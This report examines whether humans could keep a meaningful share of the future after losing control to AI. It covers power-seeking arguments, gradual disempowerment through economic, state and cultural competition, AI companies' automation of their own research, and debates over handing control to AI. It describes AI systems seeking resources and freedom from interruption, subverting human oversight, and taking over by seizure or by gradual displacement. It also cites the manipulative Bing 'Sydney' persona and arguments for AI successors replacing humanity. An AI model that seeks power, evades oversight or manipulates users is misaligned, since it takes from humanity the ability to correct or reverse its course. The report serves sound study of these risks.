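# Whether humans can keep a meaningful share of the future after losing control to AI

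## What it would mean for humans to lose control to AI

Humans would lose control to artificial intelligence (AI) if they could no longer set, correct or reverse the main direction of their civilisation. Humans are now dominant, meaning that no other kind of agent can override them collectively, largely because they are the best planners and organisers on the planet. AI systems that plan and organise better than people could end that dominance. Whether humans would also lose control, and how much of the future they might still decide afterwards, are separate questions, though writers on the subject often conflate them.

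AI already outperforms humans at a growing list of tasks, and AI tools help engineers build better AI. Firms and governments use AI in markets, offices and armed forces because it is useful there. Some of these systems pursue goals, and almost any goal is easier to reach with money, computing power and freedom from interruption, so a capable system may seek power as a means to its goal, even if it has no hatred of people. The philosopher Adam Bales lays out this argument in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (2024), though he guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably. Experts disagree sharply about the danger. Yann LeCun has called the existential threat "preposterously ridiculous", while Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him for work on modern AI, take it seriously.

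Much depends on whether AI systems are aligned, meaning that they reliably pursue what the people they serve want. Nobody yet knows how to guarantee this for very capable systems, because training favours behaviour that looks right to the trainer, and different aims can produce the same behaviour.

### Control for a person, an organisation and a species

Discussions of losing control to AI seldom define control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set goals that are plausibly attainable and would not come about anyway, and then to reach them reliably. By this definition, someone who wins the lottery did not control the outcome, because buying a ticket is not a reliable way to win, and nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. The definition covers choosing a goal as well as reaching it, so a person who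 gets everything they were manipulated into wanting has still lost some control.

To stay in control, a delivery company has to be able to choose its targets and revise them when they fail. It needs a control loop, which means repeatedly checking where the parcels are, deciding what to do and intervening. It needs enough trucks, drivers and skill to handle whatever goes wrong, which the cyberneticist Ross Ashby called requisite variety. The drivers' own goals also have to fit the company's, at least during working hours. If any one of these conditions fails badly enough, the company is no longer in control, regardless of who its director is.

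The same conditions apply to an individual. Someone who spends years with feeds and chatbots that hold their attention may come to want things they would once have rejected, and to them this feels like an honest change of mind.

In an organisation, the people who set the goals need not be the people who collect the profits. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude AI models, is an unusually clear example. Under the share structure in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a single share belonging to a company of its seven co-founders will carry 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally, but no economic rights. A separate trust, whose shares also carry no economic rights, will generally elect most of the board.

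Control is harder to define for humanity, which has no director, no agreed objectives and a control loop that nobody designed. Chin and colleagues therefore define goals functionally, so that a collective has a goal if its behaviour as a whole steers towards some states of the world. The field of mathematics, for example, has no chief executive or settled membership list, yet it keeps producing new mathematics. Humanity's goals likewise emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. Sometimes the whole control loop is visible, as when scientists detected that the ozone layer was thinning, governments agreed to ban the chemicals responsible, and the layer began to recover after the bans took effect.

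The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whose view Chin and colleagues discuss, hold that nobody can command a complex social system from outside; people can only perturb it. If so, perhaps humanity never had any control to lose. Chin and colleagues answer that the alternatives these critics recommend, such as observing how a system works and shaping its conditions, are very close to control in their sense. That seems right, but the definition also requires reliability, and one success with ozone does not make humanity reliable, especially when it also fights wars. Humanity's control is better described as partial and intermittent, and the most valuable part of it may be the ability to notice a bad course and change it.

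This definition is so broad that people lose control whenever they miss a train, as Chin and colleagues readily accept. This report is about loss of control at the level of civilisation. Even that does not require AI to gain control of anything. If AI-generated fake evidence swamps the courts, judges lose the ability to establish what happened, even though no AI has replaced them. Humanity also does not necessarily lose control of its future whenever it loses direct control of an AI system, because the system might continue to serve human goals.

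### How AI power and human power are linked

AI systems can gain power without humans losing any. Bales shows that assuming otherwise confuses two meanings of the word. Power over someone is, roughly, the ability to get them to do what they otherwise would not. Where such power is illegitimate, one side's gain is the other's loss. But both sides can gain power to do things. For example, a researcher who cures cancer gains a good deal of it, and so do the patients. The standard argument that AI will seek power concerns power to do things, so it needs further steps to show that humans end up with less.

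Disempowerment also needs taking apart. Bales distinguishes three forms:

- Domination: AI systems hold illegitimate power over people.
- Incapacitation: people lose the capacity to build decent lives, for instance because they can no longer get food and shelter or keep up social ties.
- Disenfranchisement: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Disenfranchisement is the nearest to loss of control as defined above, and it can occur among people who are well fed and personally free.

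Bales then rebuilds the argument in two ways. In one, AI systems take power over people to use their labour or to stop them interfering. This requires what Bales calls a Goldilocks zone, where AI is strong enough to overpower humans yet weak enough to need their work or be threatened by their resistance. This version is also most direct if force serves the AI better than peaceful exchange, which is far from certain because an attack invites retaliation, which humans would carry out with AI systems of their own.

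On the other route, AI systems acquire land, energy and materials for their own purposes until too little remains for people, without ever ruling anyone. This route requires systems with "broadly-scoped" goals, which extend over long times and large scales so that more is always better, but it doesn't require a Goldilocks zone. By contrast, a system that aims only to give one good stock tip within the next minute has no use for vast resources.

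Bales concluded in 2024 that the case for radical disempowerment was fairly strong if one granted the strongest assumptions about AI, but that the arguments for those assumptions were speculative. Progress since then has made the assumption of very capable AI much easier to accept, but it has given less support to the assumption of unbounded goals, on which the second route relies heavily.

### Dominance, control, influence and survival

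Suppose AI systems operate the armies and power grids and could overrule every government if they acted together, yet they faithfully carry out what governments decide. Humans have lost their dominance in this world. They are still in control, though on terms they could not enforce. (Some philosophers would already speak of domination, on the ground that an unused power to interfere is enough. Bales leaves that view open and concentrates on power that somebody exercises.)

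Humans can lose control and still have a good deal of influence. Bales imagines humanity keeping most of Earth's resources while AI systems take the rest of the Milky Way and build a civilisation across it. Humans would run a flourishing planet but have no say in nearly everything else. Whether one planet would be a meaningful share of the future is a separate question.

Humans could lose all influence and still survive. AI systems might, for reasons of their own, feed and protect a comfortable population whose wishes have no effect on how the world runs. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, treat permanent disempowerment as compatible with survival and material prosperity. They argue that anyone who predicts extinction must separately explain why survival would fail everywhere, since people live in scattered places under different conditions and some might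 adapt even to an unprecedented disaster.

The outcomes affect one another's odds. People who care whether humanity continues now make many important decisions, and Bales points out that disenfranchisement would remove this safeguard against extinction. Extinction would almost certainly end human influence, except in the strange case where people left behind a plan that AI systems carried out in their absence.

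### Sudden or gradual, reversible or permanent, one AI or many

Most writers imagine an AI takeover as AI systems seizing power quickly and against human wishes. Humans could also lose control through gradual disempowerment, in which they lose influence little by little as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture. Each handover may look sensible to the people who make it.

A rapid handover of work to AI can still be reversible. Chin and colleagues describe how Klarna, a payments company, reported that an AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents and resolving routine queries in under two minutes, compared with an average of eleven for humans. Service then deteriorated, especially in unusual cases. The chief executive conceded that cost-cutting had gone too far, and the company committed to rehiring. Klarna could reverse the change because it noticed the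 decline and could still find people to do the job.

A loss of control is permanent when people have no way to reverse it. Sienicki and Sienicki use this as the test for disempowerment. Under this test, handing authority to AI is not disempowerment as long as people keep effective decision rights, can replace the system, and have institutions that can revise the arrangement. A handover spread over fifty years might be irreversible if by the end nobody knew how to do the work, whereas a sudden seizure of power that collapsed within a week would be reversible.

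What humans keep also depends on how many AI powers there are. A single dominant AI or unified group of AIs (a "singleton") could override everyone else, so what humans kept would depend heavily on its goals. In a world with many AI powers, none could override all the rest, and Bales suggests that humans might ally with some AI systems against others. But many systems that each use modest resources could together use up what people need. Counting systems can also mislead, because a million AI agents may be copies of a few models with the same blind spots. Chin and colleagues cite an estimate that by late 2025 three companies supplied 88% of the market through which businesses connect their software to language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots.

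### What AI companies have already delegated

AI companies are among the heaviest users of AI, and they have begun to publish how much of their own work it does. Anthropic disclosed in an amended securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September 2026. The financial news site 金融界 (2026) reported in *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as the average for 2024.

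Leading research is a bigger step for AI than writing code. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The estimate is rough because it is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

Both numbers measure who does the work, but control depends on who chooses the aim, who can tell when the work is going wrong and who can stop it. A company could hand nine-tenths of its coding to AI and still do all three. Anthropic's *Economic Research* offers some evidence of such a division among Claude's users. It found that in a typical session people make most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude makes most of those about how to do it.

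However, the division is not fixed. In one internal Anthropic experiment, Claude and a human researcher each chose the next step at difficult points in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Oversight can also weaken while humans keep all their formal powers. If an engineer now contributes 45 times as much code but spends the same hours checking it, each line gets about 1/45 as much attention, unless AI does the checking too.

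For this reason, *Measuring AI R&D Automation* proposes tracking both how much research AI performs and whether human oversight keeps up, partly by counting incidents in which AI subverts that oversight. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* likewise treats the oversight of AI agents separately from the share of research they perform.

The end point of the trend would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said in June 2026 that the company had not reached this point and that doing so was not inevitable. In December, the company's chief science officer wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that such self-improvement must not happen without human oversight, given the uncertainties about alignment (Kaplan,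 2026).

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 examining Anthropic's research, the one close look outsiders have had at how fast AI development is moving. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Faster progress leaves less time to notice and correct mistakes. The public also can't easily check how fast progress is. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

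## What counts as a meaningful share of the future

Bales's imagined future, in which AI systems fill the Milky Way while humans keep a flourishing Earth, could pass for a triumph or a catastrophe. Two people might agree on every fact about it and still disagree about how much humanity had kept, because "share" can mean at least three different quantities:

- Resource share: the fraction of energy, matter, computing power and wealth that humans command.
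- Decision share: the fraction of important decisions that humans settle, in the sense that things would have gone differently had they chosen differently.
- Value share: the fraction of long-run outcomes that fit what humans value.

### How the measures come apart

The founders' special share at Anthropic carries most of the votes and no claim on the profits, so it is purely a decision share. Small holdings can also be decisive. Suppose two blocs of AI systems each hold 49% of the votes in some future council, humans hold 2%, and a simple majority wins. Any two parties can outvote the third, so humans have as much formal power as either bloc. If one bloc then gains two points from the other, it has a majority by itself, and the humans' 2% can no longer change any outcome.

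The value share can be high even when the other shares are zero. For example, AI systems might fill the galaxy with things people would have loved, for reasons unrelated to people. Such luck should not count as a share of the future. Human values have to be part of the reason things turned out as they did, for instance because people built them into the systems that made the choices.

Resources are the easiest of these to measure. Decisions are harder because they differ enormously in importance. If people chose their own furniture, spouses and mayors while AI systems directed the armies and designed the next AI systems, people would still make nearly all the decisions by simple count. The value share is harder still, because people disagree about what is good and change their minds. An essay from Forethought, a research organisation, warns against AI systems that lock in the moral beliefs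 of 21st-century humans. A civilisation that had locked in the prevailing morals of 1700 might have suited its founders, but it would have kept slavery. This is one reason to want what the AI researcher Paul Christiano calls flexible influence, which is power that people can later use for many ends, without having to know yet what they want.

### A tiny fraction of a very large economy

The fraction that humans hold and the amount that they hold can move in opposite directions. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, and humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³. Suppose AI systems one day capture nearly all of the Sun's output and leave humans one billionth of it:

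10⁻⁹ × 3.8 × 10²⁶ W = 3.8 × 10¹⁷ W ≈ 19,000 × humanity's present energy use

Among eight billion people, this comes to about 47 megawatts each, the output of a small power station. The average person today uses roughly 2.5 kilowatts, so humans would have nearly 19,000 times as much energy as they use now, but still only a billionth of the total. If votes were allocated in proportion to energy, human votes would decide a question only when the other votes were split almost exactly in half.

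*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a likely outcome if AI development continues on its current path: humans live good lives but get only a tiny part of the "cosmic endowment", the matter and energy that a space-faring civilisation could reach. AI systems that cared even slightly about human welfare could provide those lives with relatively few resources. People who focus on the good lives say that humanity turns out fine in this outcome, while those who focus on the endowment say that humanity is doomed to disempowerment.

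The blogger Scott Alexander has written about the same contrast among humans. His *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* describes an argument that, once AI does all the work and gives everyone equally good investment advice, all fortunes will grow at the same rate. Someone who owned a millionth of the world's wealth beforehand would still own a millionth of a far larger total, and would have no way to increase that share. In *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership*, Alexander urges readers who fear this outcome to give up on owning a bigger moon than everyone else.

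That advice is sensible for comfort, but some things do not grow with the economy, such as land on Earth and authority over what AI systems do next. Security also depends on relative share. A billionth of the energy can make people rich, but it gives them very little with which to defend their wealth. They would keep their 47 megawatts only as long as the holders of the rest chose to let them or were bound by some rule to do so.

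### Hard cases

The measures give different verdicts on several futures that people propose as good or tolerable outcomes.

| Case | Resource share | Decision share | Value share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-kept wards of a benevolent AI | Whatever the AI allots | None that matters | High for comfort, low for self-rule |
| Shareholders who cannot influence managers | High on paper | Close to none | Depends on the managers |
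| Humans secure on Earth with no say beyond it | Tiny | Full at home, none elsewhere | High at home, unknown elsewhere |
| Enhanced or uploaded humans | Possibly high | Possibly high | Depends on whether their values survive the change |
| Human values without humans | None | None after the handover | High, but incomplete |
| A large share held by a few people | High | High | High for those few |

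The verdict on the wards turns on whether satisfaction is all that people value. *Varieties of Doom* discusses CelestAI, a fictional AI that keeps people content in what the essay calls a terrarium, where everyone they meet is CelestAI in disguise. Somebody who wants only pleasant company gets it. Somebody who wants friends, or wants their choices to matter to anyone else, gets a convincing fake. (Biology has its own well-kept ward in the mitochondrion, once a free-living bacterium and now a component of nearly every complex cell.)

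Shareholders who can neither replace the managers nor understand the accounts are in a similar position, except that they legally own the company. As long as the dividends arrive, they won't notice that owning the company doesn't let them decide what it does until they want it to do something else.

If humans were confined to Earth, whether they had a meaningful share of the future would depend on what that share is measured against. Someone who cares about human life and its continuation would say they had nearly all of it, while someone who thinks that most of the lives and events that will ever matter lie elsewhere would say they had almost none. Even the first person would have some reason to worry, because decisions made beyond Earth could affect life on it.

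Uploading means copying a person's mind into a computer. If uploads count as human and keep the concerns of the original people, this future could do well on every measure. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* is less optimistic. It argues that even a fairly gentle transition would probably lead most biological humans to die or die out within about 10 to 80 years, undergo uploading with ambiguous consent, or leave their humanity behind much faster than they would like. If only those who merge with machines keep any influence, merging is hardly a free choice, and people who refuse may end up governed by those who accept. In the discussion of *Contra AI 2040 on Permanent Inequality*, one participant expects enhanced people, with advisers a hundred times smarter, to be good stewards of their resources, but wonders what to do about people who stay unenhanced for a million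 years. The essay itself argues that a permanent underclass is unacceptable and that the problem is solvable.

A civilisation with human values and no humans is the reverse of the wards' case. Its AI systems might write music, keep promises and look after animals because people once taught them to. But most people also want people, including their own children, to continue to exist, so a world without people cannot fully fit human values.

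The last row of the table shows that a total for "humanity" can hide inequality among humans. If ten people directed obedient AI systems that ran everything, humans would have a resource share and a decision share of 100%, but nearly every human would have nothing. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, raises a version of this worry in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He writes that anyone who sees AI as another industrial revolution will naturally feel that all humanity should share in it, rather than a small group in one country deciding who is a first-class citizen and who is a second-class one.

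In *Gradual Disempowerment Might Not Be So Bad* (2025), the AI researcher Beren Millidge grants that handing civilisation to AI would be very bad from the viewpoint of a unified humanity, but argues that it might make little practical difference to most individuals, because almost all of them already have little influence over civilisation. An ordinary voter or worker does decide almost nothing alone, but still benefits from belonging to a population that rulers and firms cannot do without. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and states have stayed aligned with human interests only because they needed human participation, and it counts a permanent loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe. If that is right, people with little power of their own could still lose a great deal when people in general lose theirs. A meaningful share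 of the future therefore has to be spread widely enough to protect people who could never exercise influence alone.

### The case for AI heirs

Some people deny that humans should want a large share at all. One reader argued this in reply to an earlier essay by Millidge, which doubts that owning capital would keep humans in charge. The reader agreed that disempowerment was probably inevitable, even if AI developed peacefully and under strict regulation, but did not think it necessarily bad. People loyal to the human species will regret its shrinking share of wealth and influence much more than people with a cosmopolitan morality, in which AI agents may deserve control over the future just as human children do.

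The reply compares humans with 18th-century aristocrats, who might have delayed the industrial revolution by some decades to protect their rank. But many aristocrats gained from industry as individuals, some became industrialists, and over time they came to care more about other people's welfare than about the dominance of their class. Humans could likewise profit from AI as individuals, come to see AI agents as people, and perhaps upload themselves and join them.

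Other readers were unpersuaded. One asked whether the writer would also hand over all their belongings, since a person who put the new owner in their moral circle would not mind. Another agreed that the cosmopolitan view would become more popular, but expected that those who held it would mostly not be human, since whoever takes over is usually glad to have done so. These replies expose a weakness in the view, because if people may adjust their values until they welcome whatever happens, every takeover counts as good and the word "good" means nothing. Cosmopolitans therefore need a standard that some successors would fail.

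The peasants and workers who gained at the aristocrats' expense already existed and had claims to a decent life. Humans today, by contrast, are still choosing whether to create AI agents that want power, and what those agents will be like. People can't wrong an agent by declining to create it, though they might well wrong one by mistreating it after they had created it.

The philosopher Derek Shiller made a more demanding argument in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017). He argued that people have strong moral reason to give future generations a much better world if they can do so with little sacrifice. People may one day be able to make artificial beings with whatever traits they choose, including a capacity for much better lives than humans have. In that case, Shiller concluded, humanity should arrange its own extinction so that the planet's resources could support those beings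 instead. His argument favours only successors whose lives go well.

Shiller's argument needs two further premises, however. One is that the artificial beings would have experiences, since machines that felt nothing would not have better lives. The other is that humans and their successors cannot both have what they need. But Earth receives only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so successors in a space-faring economy could leave the whole planet to humans and still be almost as numerous. In that case, the argument gives little support to human extinction, though it still supports letting the successors have most of everything else if their lives would be good.

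Other defenders of succession appeal to destiny, describing consciousness or value as a flame that humanity should pass to a better carrier. Ginevra Lily Davis's essay *The Silicon Man* says that "man evolved to mine the silicon" and calls humans a bootloader, the small program that starts a computer and then gives way to the operating system. Elon Musk has used the same image, calling the spread of superintelligence to the stars a success for a "biological bootloader". This argument is much weaker than Shiller's. Even if evolution led to silicon minds, people would have no duty to complete the process, just as they have no duty to spread their genes as widely as they can.

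On a milder view, humans survive and AI runs the world. In one version that Alexander has described and seems to favour, people would build a godlike AI, satisfy themselves that it was fully aligned, and ask it to arrange the world as it saw fit. Forethought's essay adds that any handoff should go to AI systems that reflect carefully on ethics and act on their conclusions, even where these depart from current practice. The essay notes that someone could oppose handing over control and still think it would be better to hand it to systems of this kind than to others.

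### The case for self-determination

Supporters and critics call this milder view "handoverism". In *Handing over humanity*, the scientist and writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports finding it common among people who build AI. One employee of a large AI company casually told Teslo that they didn't prefer permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI, but that it was the only outcome they could foresee after superintelligence, which nobody could now stop. The employee added that it was still better than everyone dying.

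Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, cites Teslo's estimate that 30% to 40% of the AI safety community supports handover, with even more support inside the AI companies. The estimate is rough. Teslo had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks and acknowledges that people close to a technology do not necessarily predict its effects well. Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI, gave a similar account of the mood at Harvard in October 2026, when he said the industry had a "silent consensus" that machines would displace humans as the driving force of society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball said that people shared an intuition that this was inevitable but did not agree that it was good. He urged his listeners to reject the consensus, and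 published the lecture as an essay under his own name, *The Silent Consensus* (2026).

Others in the industry dispute that such a consensus exists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, reports that the alignment researcher Jan Leike disavows it, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge of wanting to surrender human free will to AI. Mowshowitz finds Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements, but Williams does not believe it, citing Amodei's writings and more explicit remarks by other leaders at the company. Mowshowitz complains that most AI companies and their leaders know handover is unwanted but have no better plan. The lack of a plan matters more than anyone's private sympathies, because a company can reach a handover without choosing it.

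Teslo's objection to handover is partly about consent. It is hard to see what democracy would mean under a godlike AI, or when most of humanity would have agreed to the arrangement. An AI company has no right to give away everyone else's say. A referendum could fix this for the people who voted in it, but those born later would inherit a decision they could not reverse. Consent is so difficult here because the handover would be permanent, whereas if people could take the power back, they would only have delegated it.

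Teslo also asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough. Alexander's proposal assumes that people have already satisfied themselves of this, but if they were wrong, they could not correct the mistake after a permanent handover. Even if they were right, a fully aligned AI might give the power straight back if it found that people wanted to govern themselves. People would then govern themselves because the AI allowed it, as in the world where humans keep control but have lost their dominance.

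Jack Despain Zhou's angry essay *Spitting in the Face of Glaude* (2026) centres on the lawyerly phrase "I do not consent". Zhou argues that there is no single human will for an AI to carry out, because each person and each society is a coalition of competing wishes. Any permanent settlement of those conflicts creates permanent losers, who are right to reject it. This proves less than Zhou wants, because people with conflicting wishes still hand many decisions to doctors and courts, and nearly everyone agrees that some outcomes, such as famine, are bad. But it is a good argument against giving any one judge the final say on everything. It also makes the value share a poor substitute for the decision share, because if human values remain unsettled, people need some way to go on settling them.

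### Where the comparison with children fails

The cosmopolitan case draws much of its appeal from an analogy with parenthood. Parents have children without asking them, the children grow up with different values, and after some decades they run the world. Most people think this is as it should be. A parent who tried to control the next century after death would seem tyrannical, and it is fair to ask why humans should treat artificial descendants differently.

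Children take over because their parents grow old and die, but a species doesn't have to be replaced on any schedule, and AI systems could take over the work of people still in their thirties. Human generations also overlap for long periods, during which parents keep their property and their votes. Children are born slowly, with needs much like their parents', and spend years dependent on the people they will replace. An AI company can make a million copies of a system as soon as it has rented enough computers, and it trains that system largely to do work that customers will pay for.

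Children also resemble their parents without anyone having to engineer it. They feel pain, love particular people and fear death, so even a rebellious generation preserves most of what the previous one cared about. An AI system might share these concerns, but its makers would have to build them in and then find out whether they had succeeded.

Succession between human generations is also widely shared, because nearly every family and nation has children in the next generation. If a handful of companies made the AIs that inherited the future, most of humanity would be leaving it to successors that other people had made.

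Zhou uses the comparison to argue against the cosmopolitans. He writes that parents are right to put their own children first, and that humans are right to put people first. A parent who disinherited a daughter in favour of a more talented stranger would not seem admirably impartial. But parents may not harm the stranger, and if AI systems turn out to have experiences, their makers will owe them something. Parents owe their children care, an education and a fair chance, and can provide these without giving up the house they live in.

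## The argument that competition will take control away step by step

People could lose control of the future even if they agreed that they wanted to keep it, because each firm, government and household could have its own good reasons to hand a little more work to AI. This gradual disempowerment could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, splits the problem into two phases. In Phase 1, people have to align AI and prevent catastrophic misuse, and if they fail, they lose. If they succeed, they enter Phase 2, in which AI outperforms humans at nearly everything by a widening margin. People then have to find a stable arrangement that keeps them in control. Most research on catastrophic risk from AI concerns Phase 1. Mowshowitz knows of no good solution to Phase 2.

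### Six claims about social systems

Kulveit and colleagues set out the Phase 2 problem in six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems give people roughly what they want at present, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems on course in two ways: deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and without trying, because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
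3. As the systems come to need people less, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a failure in one can make the others worse.
6. If they fail together, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable even to keep themselves alive.

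The argument depends mostly on the idea that social systems serve people because the systems need them. Even a government that holds no elections has to find people who will pay taxes, run offices and follow orders, and it can't treat them so badly that they stop. This dependence is less visible than elections and boycotts, which naturally get the credit for keeping governments and companies decent. Kulveit and colleagues say that it is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. The lack of such a society also makes it hard to test whether this dependence is why social systems serve people.

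The list leaves out competition, though competition comes up throughout the rest of the paper. Mowshowitz would add a seventh claim, that AI systems will increasingly act without human direction because owners who insist on making the decisions themselves will lose to those who don't.

The economist Tyler Cowen found the paper unconvincing. He doubted that humans were ever in control, saw no sign that AI systems would collude against them, and expected AI systems to check and balance one another indefinitely. Mowshowitz replies that the paper's argument doesn't involve collusion, and that rivalry among AI systems makes matters worse because it forces people out. He points out that checks and balances among humans don't help monkeys.

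### The economy

Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, and roughly 60% of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most transactions therefore involve people as both buyers and workers. A customer can buy a cup of coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas want wages, and can pay for it because someone else wants the customer's work.

If one coffee importer lets an AI system pick suppliers, negotiate contracts and insure against price changes, while a competitor keeps a manager who approves every deal, the first can close its deals overnight and undercut the second. The second must then remove the manager or lose its customers. Students who see this coming don't train as buyers, and companies stop offering the training, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. After some years, few people could do the job even if a firm wanted them to. The former managers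 have less to spend, while more and more orders come from AI-run firms that buy chips, electricity and land from one another. Investors fund the businesses that fill those orders, and people lose economic influence without anyone intending it.

In a simplified projection that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from economic simulations, wages rise for a while as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before it has taken over all of them. Rising wages would therefore not show that the argument is wrong. People might also grow richer while their share of economic decisions shrank, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people would struggle to afford necessities.

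Many economists would object that there is always more work to do, and that people will find employment at whatever they are comparatively least bad at. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, accepted this in principle in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. But he thought that employing humans might be more trouble than it was worth, just as companies don't hire 12-year-olds even for a dollar an hour. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that machines might eventually do the work for less than it costs to feed a person. Wiblin's reply is stronger, because comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade but doesn't guarantee a wage that people can live on.

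### The state

Duvenaud's best-known claim is that Western states have treated their citizens well for the past 200 or 300 years because they needed them, and because countries grew fastest when people were free, owned property and ran their own lives. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told 80,000 Hours. Kulveit and colleagues write that, historically, states that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Dictators have needed people too, at least to staff the secret police, and those people could refuse an order or join a coup.

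Suppose a government gets most of its revenue from AI companies and uses AI for most police and military work. Many citizens have no job and live on a payment from the state, so they can get more money only by campaigning for a larger payment, and they have plenty of time to do it. Duvenaud imagines 30% or 40% of the population with nothing to stop them from blocking roads all day. The government used to tolerate some disruption because it needed people to move about freely and go to work, but now it can ban protest without losing much. An opposition party promises to restore the old freedoms and wins the election, then finds that the country still can't function with the roads blocked.

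Wiblin noticed a tension in this story, in which people lose their political power because they have become such effective activists. Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. If so, the decisive event is a struggle between the state and its citizens, which the citizens might win, and the loss is less smooth than the word "gradual" suggests.

Being needed does not guarantee decent treatment, since slave owners needed slaves and treated them appallingly. It protects people from being left to die, but it brings them freedom only when free people produce more than coerced ones, as Duvenaud thinks they did in industrial economies. His argument therefore explains the rise of liberal democracy better than it explains decent treatment in general.

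Oil states are the nearest existing parallel, because they live on resource rents and depend less on their citizens' labour. *Position* (2026), which proposes taxing the use of AI, argues that such states lose the incentive to look after their people, and that governments should pass the tax before AI has the same effect on them. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose citizens are well off by world standards. The Gulf monarchies show that a state with another source of income can keep its people comfortable while giving them very little say. This fits the prediction that people will lose influence quite well, but it doesn't support the prediction that they will become destitute.

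### Culture

Kulveit and colleagues treat ideas, customs and beliefs as things that spread from person to person and compete for followers. Some help the people who hold them, and others exploit those people, as parasites do. All of them have always needed human carriers, so a belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI could remove this limit by creating, passing on and consuming culture.

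The process might start with lonely people turning to AI companions, which are endlessly patient. Companies would compete for their customers' time, so the most absorbing companions would win, and people who still preferred human company would find fewer humans available. The companions would also recommend songs, news and opinions, and writers and musicians would tailor their work to get recommended, as many already do on social media. Later AI models would train on that work. Eventually most people would get their picture of the world from AI systems, and those who objected would sound old-fashioned or bigoted. Duvenaud suggests that demands to favour humans might come to count as "speciesist", and that advocating them could even become illegal in practice.

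Part of this loop has already happened on a small scale. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile and manipulative personality that called itself Sydney. Users posted their conversations, newspapers wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Kulveit and colleagues report that a few lines of prompting could then produce similar behaviour in models made by other companies. Sydney did little harm, but people and machines had together spread behaviour that nobody designed.

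### Why one failure might not be contained

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people rely on for the state to correct the economy, and for culture to correct the state, can also spread harm. Tobacco companies, for example, used their profits to influence both legislators and public attitudes towards smoking. Remedies can also move the problem from one part of society to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens recover lost income but come to depend on a state that no longer depends on them. If it regulates AI-made culture to protect them, it gains power over what they read and hear.

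In *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, Sahoo (2026) tries to show how people could lose the ability to reverse these changes. Policy myopia is the habit of attending to visible crises and neglecting slow dangers. Sahoo argues that AI systems that select information to hold people's attention would make this habit much worse. Officials would rush from crisis to crisis, and experts in prevention would leave or move to emergency response. Institutions would then delegate more to AI because they had less expertise, and would lose still more expertise as a result. The AI systems would keep applying the values people first gave them, even after people had changed their minds.

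Sahoo puts the loss of expertise into an equation. Let C be people's capacity to contest AI decisions, D the share of decisions that they delegate (from 0 to 1), and U a number that is 1 when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. Then:

C next year = C this year × (1 − 0.08 × D − 0.09 × U)

With full delegation and no practice, capacity falls by 17% a year, leaving about 3.5% after 18 years. Sahoo's simulations reach the point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 with safeguards such as a formal right to challenge decisions. Protected budgets for institutions that plan far ahead extend this to about 38 years.

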